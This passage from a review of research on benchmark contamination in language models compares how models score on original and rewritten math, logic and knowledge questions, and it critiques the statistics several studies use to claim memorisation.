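| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 | −0.2 |
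| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 | −0.9 |

In the full results, 22 of 25 models did better on the original questions than on the rewritten ones. Some rows look unreliable, because five base models have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the rewritten sets as their instruction-tuned versions, which is probably a copying error. When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, a semi-factual edit, the original scores were much closer to the middle of the spread of scores on the rewritten sets than when they changed the numbers. They suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops, and argued that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

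The paper's largest drops in accuracy came from a different edit, adding an irrelevant remark. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then double the first day's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such questions and o1-preview 77.4%. The remark doesn't change the correct answer, so recalling that answer would have helped. These failures suggest that the models follow templates that use every number, or that they treat the remark as relevant, as a person might, because people usually mention details for a reason.

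Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, disputed both the statistics and the explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it notable that a model's score varied between question sets that differed only in names and numbers. Ivanova and colleagues replied that scores will vary for any solver that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. With 100 questions, the standard-error formula given earlier predicts that Llama3-8B-instruct's scores will typically vary by about 4.4 points, more than the 2.9 observed. The formula overestimates the variation because it treats all questions as equally hard, when a model will solve some templates with almost any numbers and others with hardly any.

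Whether the drops are significant depends heavily on the test. Gemma2-9B-it scored 87% on the original questions and averaged 7.9 points lower across the 50 sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which treats the original score as exact. The only uncertainty is then in the average of the 50 sets, which has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.4 points, so the gap is about 19 standard errors. Ivanova and colleagues object that the original score is itself an estimate from 100 questions, and favour a two-sample z-test. This raises the standard error to √(0.79 × 0.21 × (1/100 + 1/5000)), or about 4.1 points, and the gap falls to 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

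Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that an ideal reasoner either understands a question or doesn't, so changing the names in it should never change the result. This is a fair description of an ideal reasoner, but a model can fall short of it by making careless mistakes, without having memorised anything.

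The t-test does not account for chance in the choice of the original numbers, and the z-test does not account for both sets coming from the same 100 templates. A simpler approach is to treat the original questions as a 51st set, as in the last column of the table. By this measure, the original scores of Mistral-7B-instruct and Gemma2-9B-it are unusually high, and those of GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama3-8B-instruct are not. The 22 higher scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every model was tested on the same 100 originals, and if those happen to have easy numbers, every model benefits.

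The original questions may well have easy numbers. In the one template the paper prints in full, the original question has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes in sums of different lengths. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers nearer the original. If other templates are similar, this 4.5-point difference could account for most of the model's 5.9-point gap. For Llama3-8B-instruct they estimated a difference of only 0.8 points, and that model's accuracy had not dropped.

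Mirzadeh and colleagues answer that arithmetic is not the main problem. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9B-it's responses and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten questions. But the difference adds up over several steps. For a question with four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points. Most of this model's gap therefore needs another explanation, and contamination remains a reasonable one.

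Later models also score slightly lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, by an average of 2.4 points in the 2026 study by Singh and colleagues. Some GSM-Symbolic questions are unanswerable, such as the one about Andre's cod, and a few faulty questions would be enough to keep a nearly perfect model 2 points below its GSM8K score.

### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

Changing a number in a problem usually doesn't change how to solve it, so a model that follows a template still passes. Huang, Guo and colleagues wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Both versions change the answer while altering as little of the text as possible, but the original method still works on only one of them.

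In one original question, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edit for which the original method no longer works, the three present in a particular order, and the required probability is that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. Order now matters, so there are 720 possible choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order, so 20 choices meet the condition and the answer is 1/36.

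The table shows accuracy for some of the 18 models, then for all of them on average.

| Model | Original | Edit that keeps the method | Edit that breaks the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Average of 18 models | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
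| Average, problems from MATH's training set | 55.9% | 51.7% | 34.9% |
| Average, problems from MATH's test set | 51.2% | 51.1% | 33.0% |

The last two rows may be the most informative. MATH has about 7,500 training problems, which developers are free to train on, and a separate test set. Edits that keep the method lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.2 points on problems from the training set and 0.1 on problems from the test set. If the edits had only made problems harder, scores on both should have fallen. One small model, MetaMath-13B, accounts for a good part of the contrast. It went from 53 correct answers to 12 on the 164 training problems, and from 6 to 9 on the 115 test problems. Without it, the average drops are 3.0 points on the training problems and 0.3 on the test problems.

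Edits that break the method lower scores far more, by 21.0 points on training problems and 18.2 on test problems. The drop is nearly as large on the test problems, which the models were less likely to have seen, so exposure to particular questions can explain little of it. Much of it must come from difficulty, because the annotators were told to make problems that need "harder problem-solving skills".

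Huang, Guo and colleagues nevertheless attribute many of the errors to a kind of memorisation, in which a model applies a technique it has learned without checking whether it still fits. From 20 errors by each model, they estimate that this explains 40% of o1-mini's mistakes (8 of the 20) and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (5 of the 20). These estimates are very rough because they rest on so few errors, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of why a model went wrong.

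Counting how many wrong answers match the original problem's answer is a more objective check. For most models, fewer than 10% did, though the share was higher for o1-mini and two Gemini models on the edits that break the method. When the researchers read these responses, they found only one that repeated the model's response to the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error on the seating problem is more typical. The model correctly concluded that the three presenters must sit consecutively, but it didn't account for their order and answered 1/12. A student who had never seen the original could easily make the same mistake.

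In another experiment, the researchers put the original problem and its solution in the prompt alongside the edited problem. This helped nearly every model on the edits that keep the method. On those that break it, the example helped with some problems but led models to fail others that they had solved without it, and most models improved by less than 5% overall.

### Invented arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to generate new rules for arithmetic and applies them to calculations from GSM8K's solutions. The nine types of rule include negating every result, adding a constant, swapping two digits and reversing the digits of every number. For example, swapping 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping them again gives 133. A new random seed produces a new test, so nobody can leak the questions in advance.

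The program can state the rule, show solved examples, or do both. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule alone, 87.2% with 512 examples and no rule, and 96.4% with both. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, scored 81.7%, 51.1% and 81.8% in the same three conditions. Working out an unstated rule was much harder for most models than following a stated one. A test with only examples requires a model to work out the rule and then apply it, so a low score doesn't show that the model can't calculate in an unfamiliar system.

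Most models still scored nearly 20% when given neither the rule nor examples, because the new answer is sometimes the same as the ordinary one. In the paper's sample question, 11 + 77 becomes 77 + 11 when 1 and 7 are swapped, and the answer is 88 either way. Such questions can't distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that ignores it, and a test builder could easily have the program discard them.

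When O'Brien and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers, they found that with few examples the model often gave the ordinary answer. With more examples, it did this less often and made more mistakes that fitted neither the old rule nor the new one, which suggests that it was trying to apply the new rule but getting it wrong. Any competent model can add 15 and 4, so the answer 19 shows only that the model used ordinary addition, not that it remembered this sum from GSM8K, although O'Brien and colleagues describe the ordinary answers as memorised knowledge.

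### Letter strings and the counting objection

A dispute over analogies shows how hard it is to tell what an altered rule tests. In a typical problem, abcd changes to abce, and the task is to change ijkl in the same way, giving ijkm. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on most problems of this type.

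Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, suspected that GPT-3 had benefited from familiar material, so they set analogy problems in shuffled alphabets and in alphabets made of symbols. In the alphabet c f a h b e d g, for example, if cfa changes to cfh, then bed should change to beg, because g follows d. A model that falls back on the usual alphabet would answer bee. People did well on the altered problems, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the generality of human analogy-making.

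Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that the altered problems also require counting. In the ordinary alphabet, a model knows which letter comes next or two places later. In a shuffled one, it has to find each letter's position and count from there, and language models of the time were known to be bad at counting. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

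The reply is persuasive about what GPT-4 could do with help. The code can look up positions, but the model still has to work out the analogy, which is that the last letter moves one place along. The reply is less persuasive as an explanation of every failure, since finding the next letter in a printed list takes very little counting. A person who can count without a computer also has an ability that GPT-4 lacked, even if it isn't the ability to see analogies.

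Lewis and Mitchell tested people, which many studies don't do. Wu and colleagues only hypothesised that people would cope with the altered rules if they had enough time. They also conceded that there may be no objective way to match difficulty, because base 11 has an extra digit to learn, while sums in base 9 tend to be longer. O'Brien and colleagues left out a human baseline because of the cost, and because it is hard to choose a fair time limit for someone who has to read hundreds of examples.

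A human baseline shows whether a changed rule is harder for people. The rule may still be harder for a model for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as the letter-string dispute shows, so a matched control is also needed. For letter strings, the control could be a question that requires the same counting in the shuffled alphabet but no analogy. For number edits, it could be a set of similar problems that the model is less likely to have seen, edited in the same way. MATH's test problems are such a control, so the contrast of 4.2 points with 0.1 is better evidence of memorisation than the much larger drop on the edits that break the method.

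### Both kinds of edit on the same questions

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) applied a counterfactual and a semi-factual edit to the same questions. They were studying whether models reach an answer internally before writing out any reasoning. They tested three sizes of Qwen, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. The models could sometimes answer with no written reasoning, which might mean that they had worked the answer out internally or memorised it.

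For each model, Liu and colleagues took the questions it had answered correctly at least once in ten attempts without written reasoning. They changed one number in each question and counted how often the model returned the old answer. They also paraphrased the original questions, keeping every number, and measured accuracy. The table gives the results for the English questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Number edit, no written reasoning: old answer returned | Number edit, with reasoning: old answer returned | Paraphrase, no written reasoning: correct | Paraphrase, with reasoning: correct |
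|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised some answers but mostly recompute them. The paraphrase results are evidence against memory for exact wording, at least when the models write out their reasoning. Paraphrases alone can't rule out that the models recognise a reworded question and recall its answer, but the number edits test for this. If all these correct answers had come from recognising the question, the models would have returned the old answer to the edited questions far more often than 16% to 32% of the time.

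The old-answer rates probably overstate memorisation. A check with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that about 10% of the number edits had left the answer unchanged, which could account for half of the 32-billion-parameter model's 20% rate. The models also had ten attempts, and if one match in ten is enough to count, a rate of 32% could come from a chance of only about 4% per attempt. Without written reasoning, ten quick guesses at a slightly altered sum might well include the old answer by accident.

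The paraphrase scores for models answering without written reasoning also need to be read with caution, because Liu and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly at least once. Chance alone would therefore produce some of the 32-billion-parameter model's 19% failure rate.

The claim that models mostly recompute also depends on how often they gave the new correct answer, which the comparison leaves out. A model that doesn't return the old answer may have solved the edited question or may have got it wrong. In Swahili, the smallest model returned the old answer to 52% of the edited questions without written reasoning and to 19% with it. This drop may not show a change from recall to reasoning. With written reasoning, the model solved only 35% of the paraphrases, so many of its new answers to the edited questions were probably wrong.

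Both edits start from the same questions, so the results can also be combined question by question. A model behaves like a recogniser on a question if it solves the paraphrase but returns the old answer after the number edit. With written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 99% of the English paraphrases and returned the old answer on 20% of the number-edited questions, so it must have done both on at least 19% of the questions. Up to about 10% could be questions whose answer never changed, which leaves about 9% on which the model may have recognised the problem. Running those questions repeatedly would show whether the model returns the old answer consistently or only once in ten tries.

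## Rewrites that replace facts or answer options in knowledge questions

A model can calculate how many rolls a baker has left, but it must have learned which country the United States declared war on in April 1917. A fair test of such knowledge therefore can't simply penalize recall.

Test builders rewrite knowledge questions in two ways. Some change the facts in a passage and give it to the model, so that the answer has to come from the passage. Others leave the facts alone and remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question. Both can be counterfactual edits, because the correct response changes.

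Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took the first approach. In one of their passages, the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany, so the correct answer to a question about whom it fought becomes Taiwan. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

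M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is how often the model gives the original answer to the altered question, and p_s is how often it gives the new one. A model that gives the original answer 20% of the time, the new answer 50% and other answers 30% has a ratio of 0.29. The ratio excludes the other answers, which made up a large share of their results. Those answers show that the change confused the model, but not that it recalled the original answer.

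A passage about war with Taiwan is also false, so a model that has learned some history has good reason to discount it. Using an invented country instead avoids this conflict, because the model has no stored facts about it.

### Real passages with invented names

*MemoReason*, the September 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier, uses invented names throughout. Its researchers built it in five steps:

1. They chose the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each.
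2. They labelled every name, date and number that could change, using 14 types such as person, place and award. Related words share a label, so a country and the word for its people change together.
3. They wrote rules for the new values. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in order, and nobody can live to 800.
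4. They filled in a replacement table that pairs each real item with an invented one. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed names, web and Wikipedia searches checked that they didn't already exist, and a solver chose numbers that obeyed the rules.
5. They repeated the replacement ten times for each passage, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

The rules are a practical answer to Goodman's problem of which facts to hold fixed when one changes. Claude drafted the rules, labels and questions, but 15 people then spent about 200 hours checking them, and almost half of the questions and answers needed human intervention.

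The questions fall into four classes. Extractive questions ask for something the passage states, while arithmetic, temporal and inference questions require some reasoning. For each class, every passage has one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the model should decline because the passage doesn't answer it.

One fictitious passage describes Velanthor, a country that was liberated in 1938 and adopted its current system of government in 1949. The question asks how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11. The original is apparently the article on France, where the dates would be 1944 and 1958 and the answer 14. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 9, which is wrong for both countries.

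The table gives results for all nine models. The last column, the "shortcut rate", is the share of a model's wrong answers to fictitious reasoning questions that match the original answer.

| Model | Original passages | Invented names | Score gap, all questions | Score gap, reasoning questions with changed answers | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 3.4 points | 7.8 points | 2.0% |
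| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 3.4 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 | 6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 3.1 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1% | 86.3% | 2.7 | 6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 1.3 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 5.3 | 8.1 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3% | 76.9% | 1.4 | 6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3% | 66.4% | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.5% |

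The abstract's figure of "up to 15.7%" is OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's drop on inference questions, the class with the largest drop for most models. The gaps over all questions are smaller partly because some models got better at declining unanswerable questions once invented names replaced the real ones. When a passage about a real subject lacks the answer, a model may supply it from memory.

The shortcut rates are low, but the way they are calculated can understate the share of wrong answers that are old answers. Each rate is the share of old answers among a question's failures, averaged over all the questions, with those that had no failures counted as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 325 wrong answers to the ten versions of 300 reasoning questions. Its rate of 2.0% is equivalent to six questions on which every failure was the old answer. Depending on how many versions of those questions it failed,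 between 6 and 60 of its 325 wrong answers were old ones, or 2% to 18%. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which gave 1,634 wrong answers, the share can't be above 5%.

Most of the errors therefore did not come from recalling the original answer, so familiar names must help in some other way. Perhaps a model can keep track of Charles de Gaulle through a long passage more easily than an invented name such as Tarvien Molquesp. If so, the gap measures how well models read unfamiliar text, which matters in practice but isn't memorisation of test questions. *MemoReason* also counted how often each passage's real names occur in the training data of OLMo-3-7B-Think, and found no clear relationship between that count and the size of the gap (r = −0.10).

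They also replaced only the names, or only the numbers and dates, in the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct lost 3.8 points with new names and 0.6 with new numbers and dates. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 1.7 and 4.5 points respectively, so unfamiliar names can't be the whole explanation.

People might find invented names harder too. *Beyond Math* (2024) tested this for stories by asking people 100 questions twice, first with the characters' original names and then with replacements. Their accuracy was stable, and nobody found a question that the new names made unsolvable. But everyone saw the original versions first, so practice could have hidden a small loss.

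### Why CofCA's larger gap is harder to interpret

An earlier benchmark showed much larger gaps. For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model replace the names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages. They then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and used a model to write new questions that combine two, three or four facts. For comparison, they took 900 questions from three existing benchmarks based on Wikipedia. GPT-4's answers exactly matched the reference 69.9% of the time on HotpotQA, one of the three, and 53.1% on the new two-fact questions.

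*MemoReason* argues that these are different questions about different passages, so a difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap. Rewriting a passage can also change its sentence structure, where the evidence appears, and the steps that lead to the answer. Without a matching original question, nobody can check whether a wrong answer is the one that was correct before the rewrite.

The results in *CofCA* support this objection. GPT-4 scored 57.3% on MuSiQue, another of the three existing benchmarks, so its scores on two sets of real questions differed by 12.6 points. If the researchers had compared against MuSiQue alone, the gap would have been about 4 points instead of 17.

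A smaller experiment by Wu and colleagues is better controlled. They used 300 HotpotQA passages, with only questions that combine two facts, and tested each stage of the rewriting separately. GPT-4 scored 71.4% on the originals, 65.6% after the names and phrases were replaced, and 63.5% after the translation. Across six models, the replacements lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, and the translation lowered them by another 2 to 3, although it should not change the facts. At least part of *CofCA*'s gap therefore comes from the rewording.

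Wu and colleagues also split each question into its component questions. On the two-fact set, GPT-3.5 answered the full question correctly 31% of the time, but in more than half of those cases it got at least one component wrong. It couldn't have remembered newly invented facts, so it must have reached many correct answers by guessing or by some other shortcut. Using new facts therefore doesn't guarantee that a correct answer came from the intended steps.

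### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

A model that gives the old answer to an altered passage may have understood the passage and rejected it. Researchers call this disagreement between the passage and the model's memory a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between two supplied texts and from inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge.

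How often models follow the passage depends on how the test presents it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models stuck to well-known facts more often than obscure ones.

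The instructions mattered even more. The five models in the study followed the document nearly every time when told to answer only from it, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A test that doesn't specify which source to use will therefore count some sensible scepticism about the document as memorisation.

*MemoReason* controls for this by telling models to use only the document and by using invented names, which leave little to contradict. Its researchers also softened descriptions that would identify the original, such as "the greatest sprinter". To measure the effect of conflict, they replaced only some of the names and numbers, so that real subjects appeared beside false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% with 80% of the items replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Six of the seven models tested scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher with full replacement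 than at their lowest. Conflict may therefore make partly rewritten passages slightly harder, but it explains little of the gap when everything is invented.

### Removing the correct option

The second approach needs no passage. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They argue that a model can't find this answer by matching the question to text it has seen, so it has to reject every other option.

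They applied the edit to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance questions that has never been public. They also tested professional translations of both sets. The paper lists results for 16 models. The table gives results for the original languages and, like the paper, shows relative drops.

| Model | MMLU: original → rewritten | Relative drop | UNED-Access: original → rewritten | Relative drop |
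|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 27% | 93% → 79% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 17% | 77% → 65% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 31% | 84% → 69% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 53% | 89% → 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% → 30% | 62% | 77% → 41% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% → 9% | 86% | 68% → 10% | 85% |
| Average of 16 models | 66% → 30% | 57% | 69% → 38% | 50% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the larger drop on MMLU as a sign of contamination. The average drop is about 36 points on MMLU and 31 on UNED-Access. The UNED-Access questions were never public, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, and something else must cause most of the drop on that set and probably on MMLU too. If the two sets are otherwise alike, contamination would explain about 4 points of the MMLU drop.

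The translations don't support the contamination explanation. If contamination explained the drops, scores should fall less on translated questions when the correct option is removed, because a model is less likely to have seen those questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues say this is what happened, but their average drops are slightly larger for the translations than for the originals in both sets, at 58.4% against 56.9% on MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% on UNED-Access.

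They also emphasise that the most accurate model, o3-mini, was not the most robust. The two rankings can differ because finding a familiar answer and rejecting three wrong ones are different skills, but the evidence here is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest relative drop on both English sets, but o3-mini had the smallest on both Spanish sets and scored higher than DeepSeek-R1-70B on the rewritten questions in all four. DeepSeek-R1-70B also scored strangely low on the original UNED-Access questions in English (60%, against 77% in Spanish). If some of its answers were misread, that could have lowered this score and made its drop in English look smaller.

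Results were similar on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution in 100 of its questions and asked six models to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, again lost the least. The final test had only 68 questions, however, so DeepSeek-R1's loss amounts to six answers.

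The test had only 68 questions because a clinician checked whether "None of the other answers" was now correct in each one, and a third were left out. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had no such check. They used a program to remove questions with options such as "All of the above", and kept about 95% of MMLU.

This method can easily produce faulty questions. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) cite an MMLU question that asks for the name of an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but if that option is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They used GPT-4o to screen the questions and judged the substitution suitable for 73% of those in science and mathematics but only about half of those in the social sciences.

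### Why models avoid the exclusion option

A model can still use a memorised answer after the correct option is removed. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, with the options Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model that has memorised Canberra as the answer can rule out the three cities and choose the last option. The edit is a better test for a model that has stored only the letter of the answer, or that can recognise the right option but can't produce it unaided.

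GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the rewritten MMLU questions. A model that couldn't find its memorised answer and guessed would score about 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo must be avoiding the exclusion option, perhaps because that option is rarely correct in the exams in its training data.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on suitable MMLU questions before and after replacing one option with "None of the above". Average accuracy was 73.8% on the originals, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right one. The phrase therefore lowers accuracy only a little unless it is the correct answer. Tam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "None of the above" was correct, so much of the difficulty is not specific to language models.

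Training can reduce models' reluctance to choose "None of the above". When Tam and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on questions of this kind, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "None of the above" was correct, and its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. But accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where "None of the above" was a wrong option, so part of the gain came from the model becoming more likely to choose it. Averaging accuracy across the two versions removes much of this effect and leaves a gain of about 10 points.

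Rejecting every option is also harder than finding the best one. If a model has a 90% chance of correctly rejecting each of three wrong options, and the judgements are independent, it will reject all three only 73% of the time. In mathematics, the model can avoid judging each option by calculating the answer and seeing that it isn't listed. Consistent with this, Tam and colleagues found that the drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in college mathematics.

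How often models choose "none of the above" also depends on how plausible the wrong options are. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists of options and added "none of the above". Models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the remaining choices were random, but 79% to 88% of the time when they were HotpotQA's own wrong options. This comparison can distinguish a bias against "none of the above" from difficulty rejecting plausible wrong options, because a model with that bias should avoid that option even when the other choices are random.

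Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tested newer models and controlled for missing knowledge by counting only mathematics questions that a model had answered correctly in all its runs on the original. They removed the correct option, let the models abstain, and warned them that there might be no valid option and that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4%.

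Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when told only about the penalty, and 9.1% of the time when also warned that every option might be wrong. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. Many of the errors seem to come from assuming that one of the options must be correct, which is normally a safe assumption in an exam.

The errors that remain are harder to explain. Despite the warning, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 42.2% of the time on a smaller set of MMLU questions from many subjects, again on questions it had reliably answered before. It may have earlier recognised the right options without being able to produce the answers itself, or it may have doubted its own answer when it wasn't listed. Asking the same questions without options would help distinguish these explanations.

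## Tests on models whose exposure to the questions is known

Most models tested so far were trained on secret data, so outsiders don't know which benchmark questions it included. Several explanations are therefore possible whether or not scores differ between the original and rewritten questions.

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by controlling the exposure. They take a model that has not seen the test questions, train a copy on them, and test both models on the original and rewritten versions. Here is an invented example.

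| | Original set | Rewritten set | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| Contaminated model | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Effect of exposure | 35 points | 24 points | 11 points |

Exposure added 35 points to the contaminated model's score on the original questions, but its score fell by only 15 points on the rewritten set. Harder wording accounts for 4 of those 15 points, so rewriting removed only 11 of the 35 points gained from exposure. The model's 80% on the rewritten set is still 24 points too high. Someone who tested only this model would see the 15-point gap and might mistake it for the full effect of exposure.

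### Small models trained on copies of a test

The simplest case is a model that can only remember. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. Models trained with ten copies or fewer did little better than uncontaminated ones, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

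The researchers then reworded the problems in one version of the test and changed the numbers in another. Scores on both fell to 0.04% or less, the same as for models that had never seen the test. This shows that models can memorise questions by their exact wording, and that both kinds of edit can reveal it. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and couldn't solve competition problems at all, so problem-solving ability could not have affected their scores.

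Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 also cut scores about 40-fold for models trained on 1,000 copies, to the level of uncontaminated models. A model that recites a long solution has to get every token right, or at least avoid straying from the solution. If it had a 99% chance of choosing each token correctly, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Singh and colleagues used 0.01, well below that level, and Huang and colleagues used 0.7, which is above it, though larger models may recite more reliably.

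### Knights and Knaves

A more capable model can recall some answers and work out others. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this mixture in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using Knights and Knaves puzzles. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which.

Suppose Ann says "Bo is a knave" and Bo says "Ann and I are the same kind." If Bo were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement would make Bo a knave, which is a contradiction. So Bo is a knave. His statement is false, which makes Ann a knight.

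In symbols, let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution for N people has to make this formula true:

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

The symbol ⇔ means that its two sides are both true or both false. One program generates random puzzles in this form and another finds their solutions. A third changes a puzzle slightly so that its solution is different. For example, if Ann says "Bo is a knight" instead, both of them are knights.

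Xie and colleagues made two logic-level edits, replacing either a whole statement or one part of it. These are counterfactual edits, and a program computes the new answers. Their language-level edits, such as giving the people unusual names, renaming the two roles and reordering the statements, don't change the logic. They also class swapping the meanings of "knight" and "knave" as a language-level edit, but it is closer to changing the rules, as in base-9 arithmetic.

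They trained two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on puzzles with two to eight people, usually 1,000 of each size. GPT-4o-mini learned to answer nearly all of its training puzzles on the easier sizes. To measure how much of this was memorisation, they defined a score called LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after an edit. LiMem is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves before the edit but not after it. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the edit, its LiMem score is 0.5.

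A model can have a LiMem score above zero without having memorised anything. Suppose it has an 80% chance of solving any puzzle, original or edited. Out of 100 puzzles, it solves about 80 originals but only about 64 of those again after the edit, and the difference of 16 gives it a LiMem score of 0.16. For a chance p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right half the time. The weaker model therefore looks as if it has memorised more.

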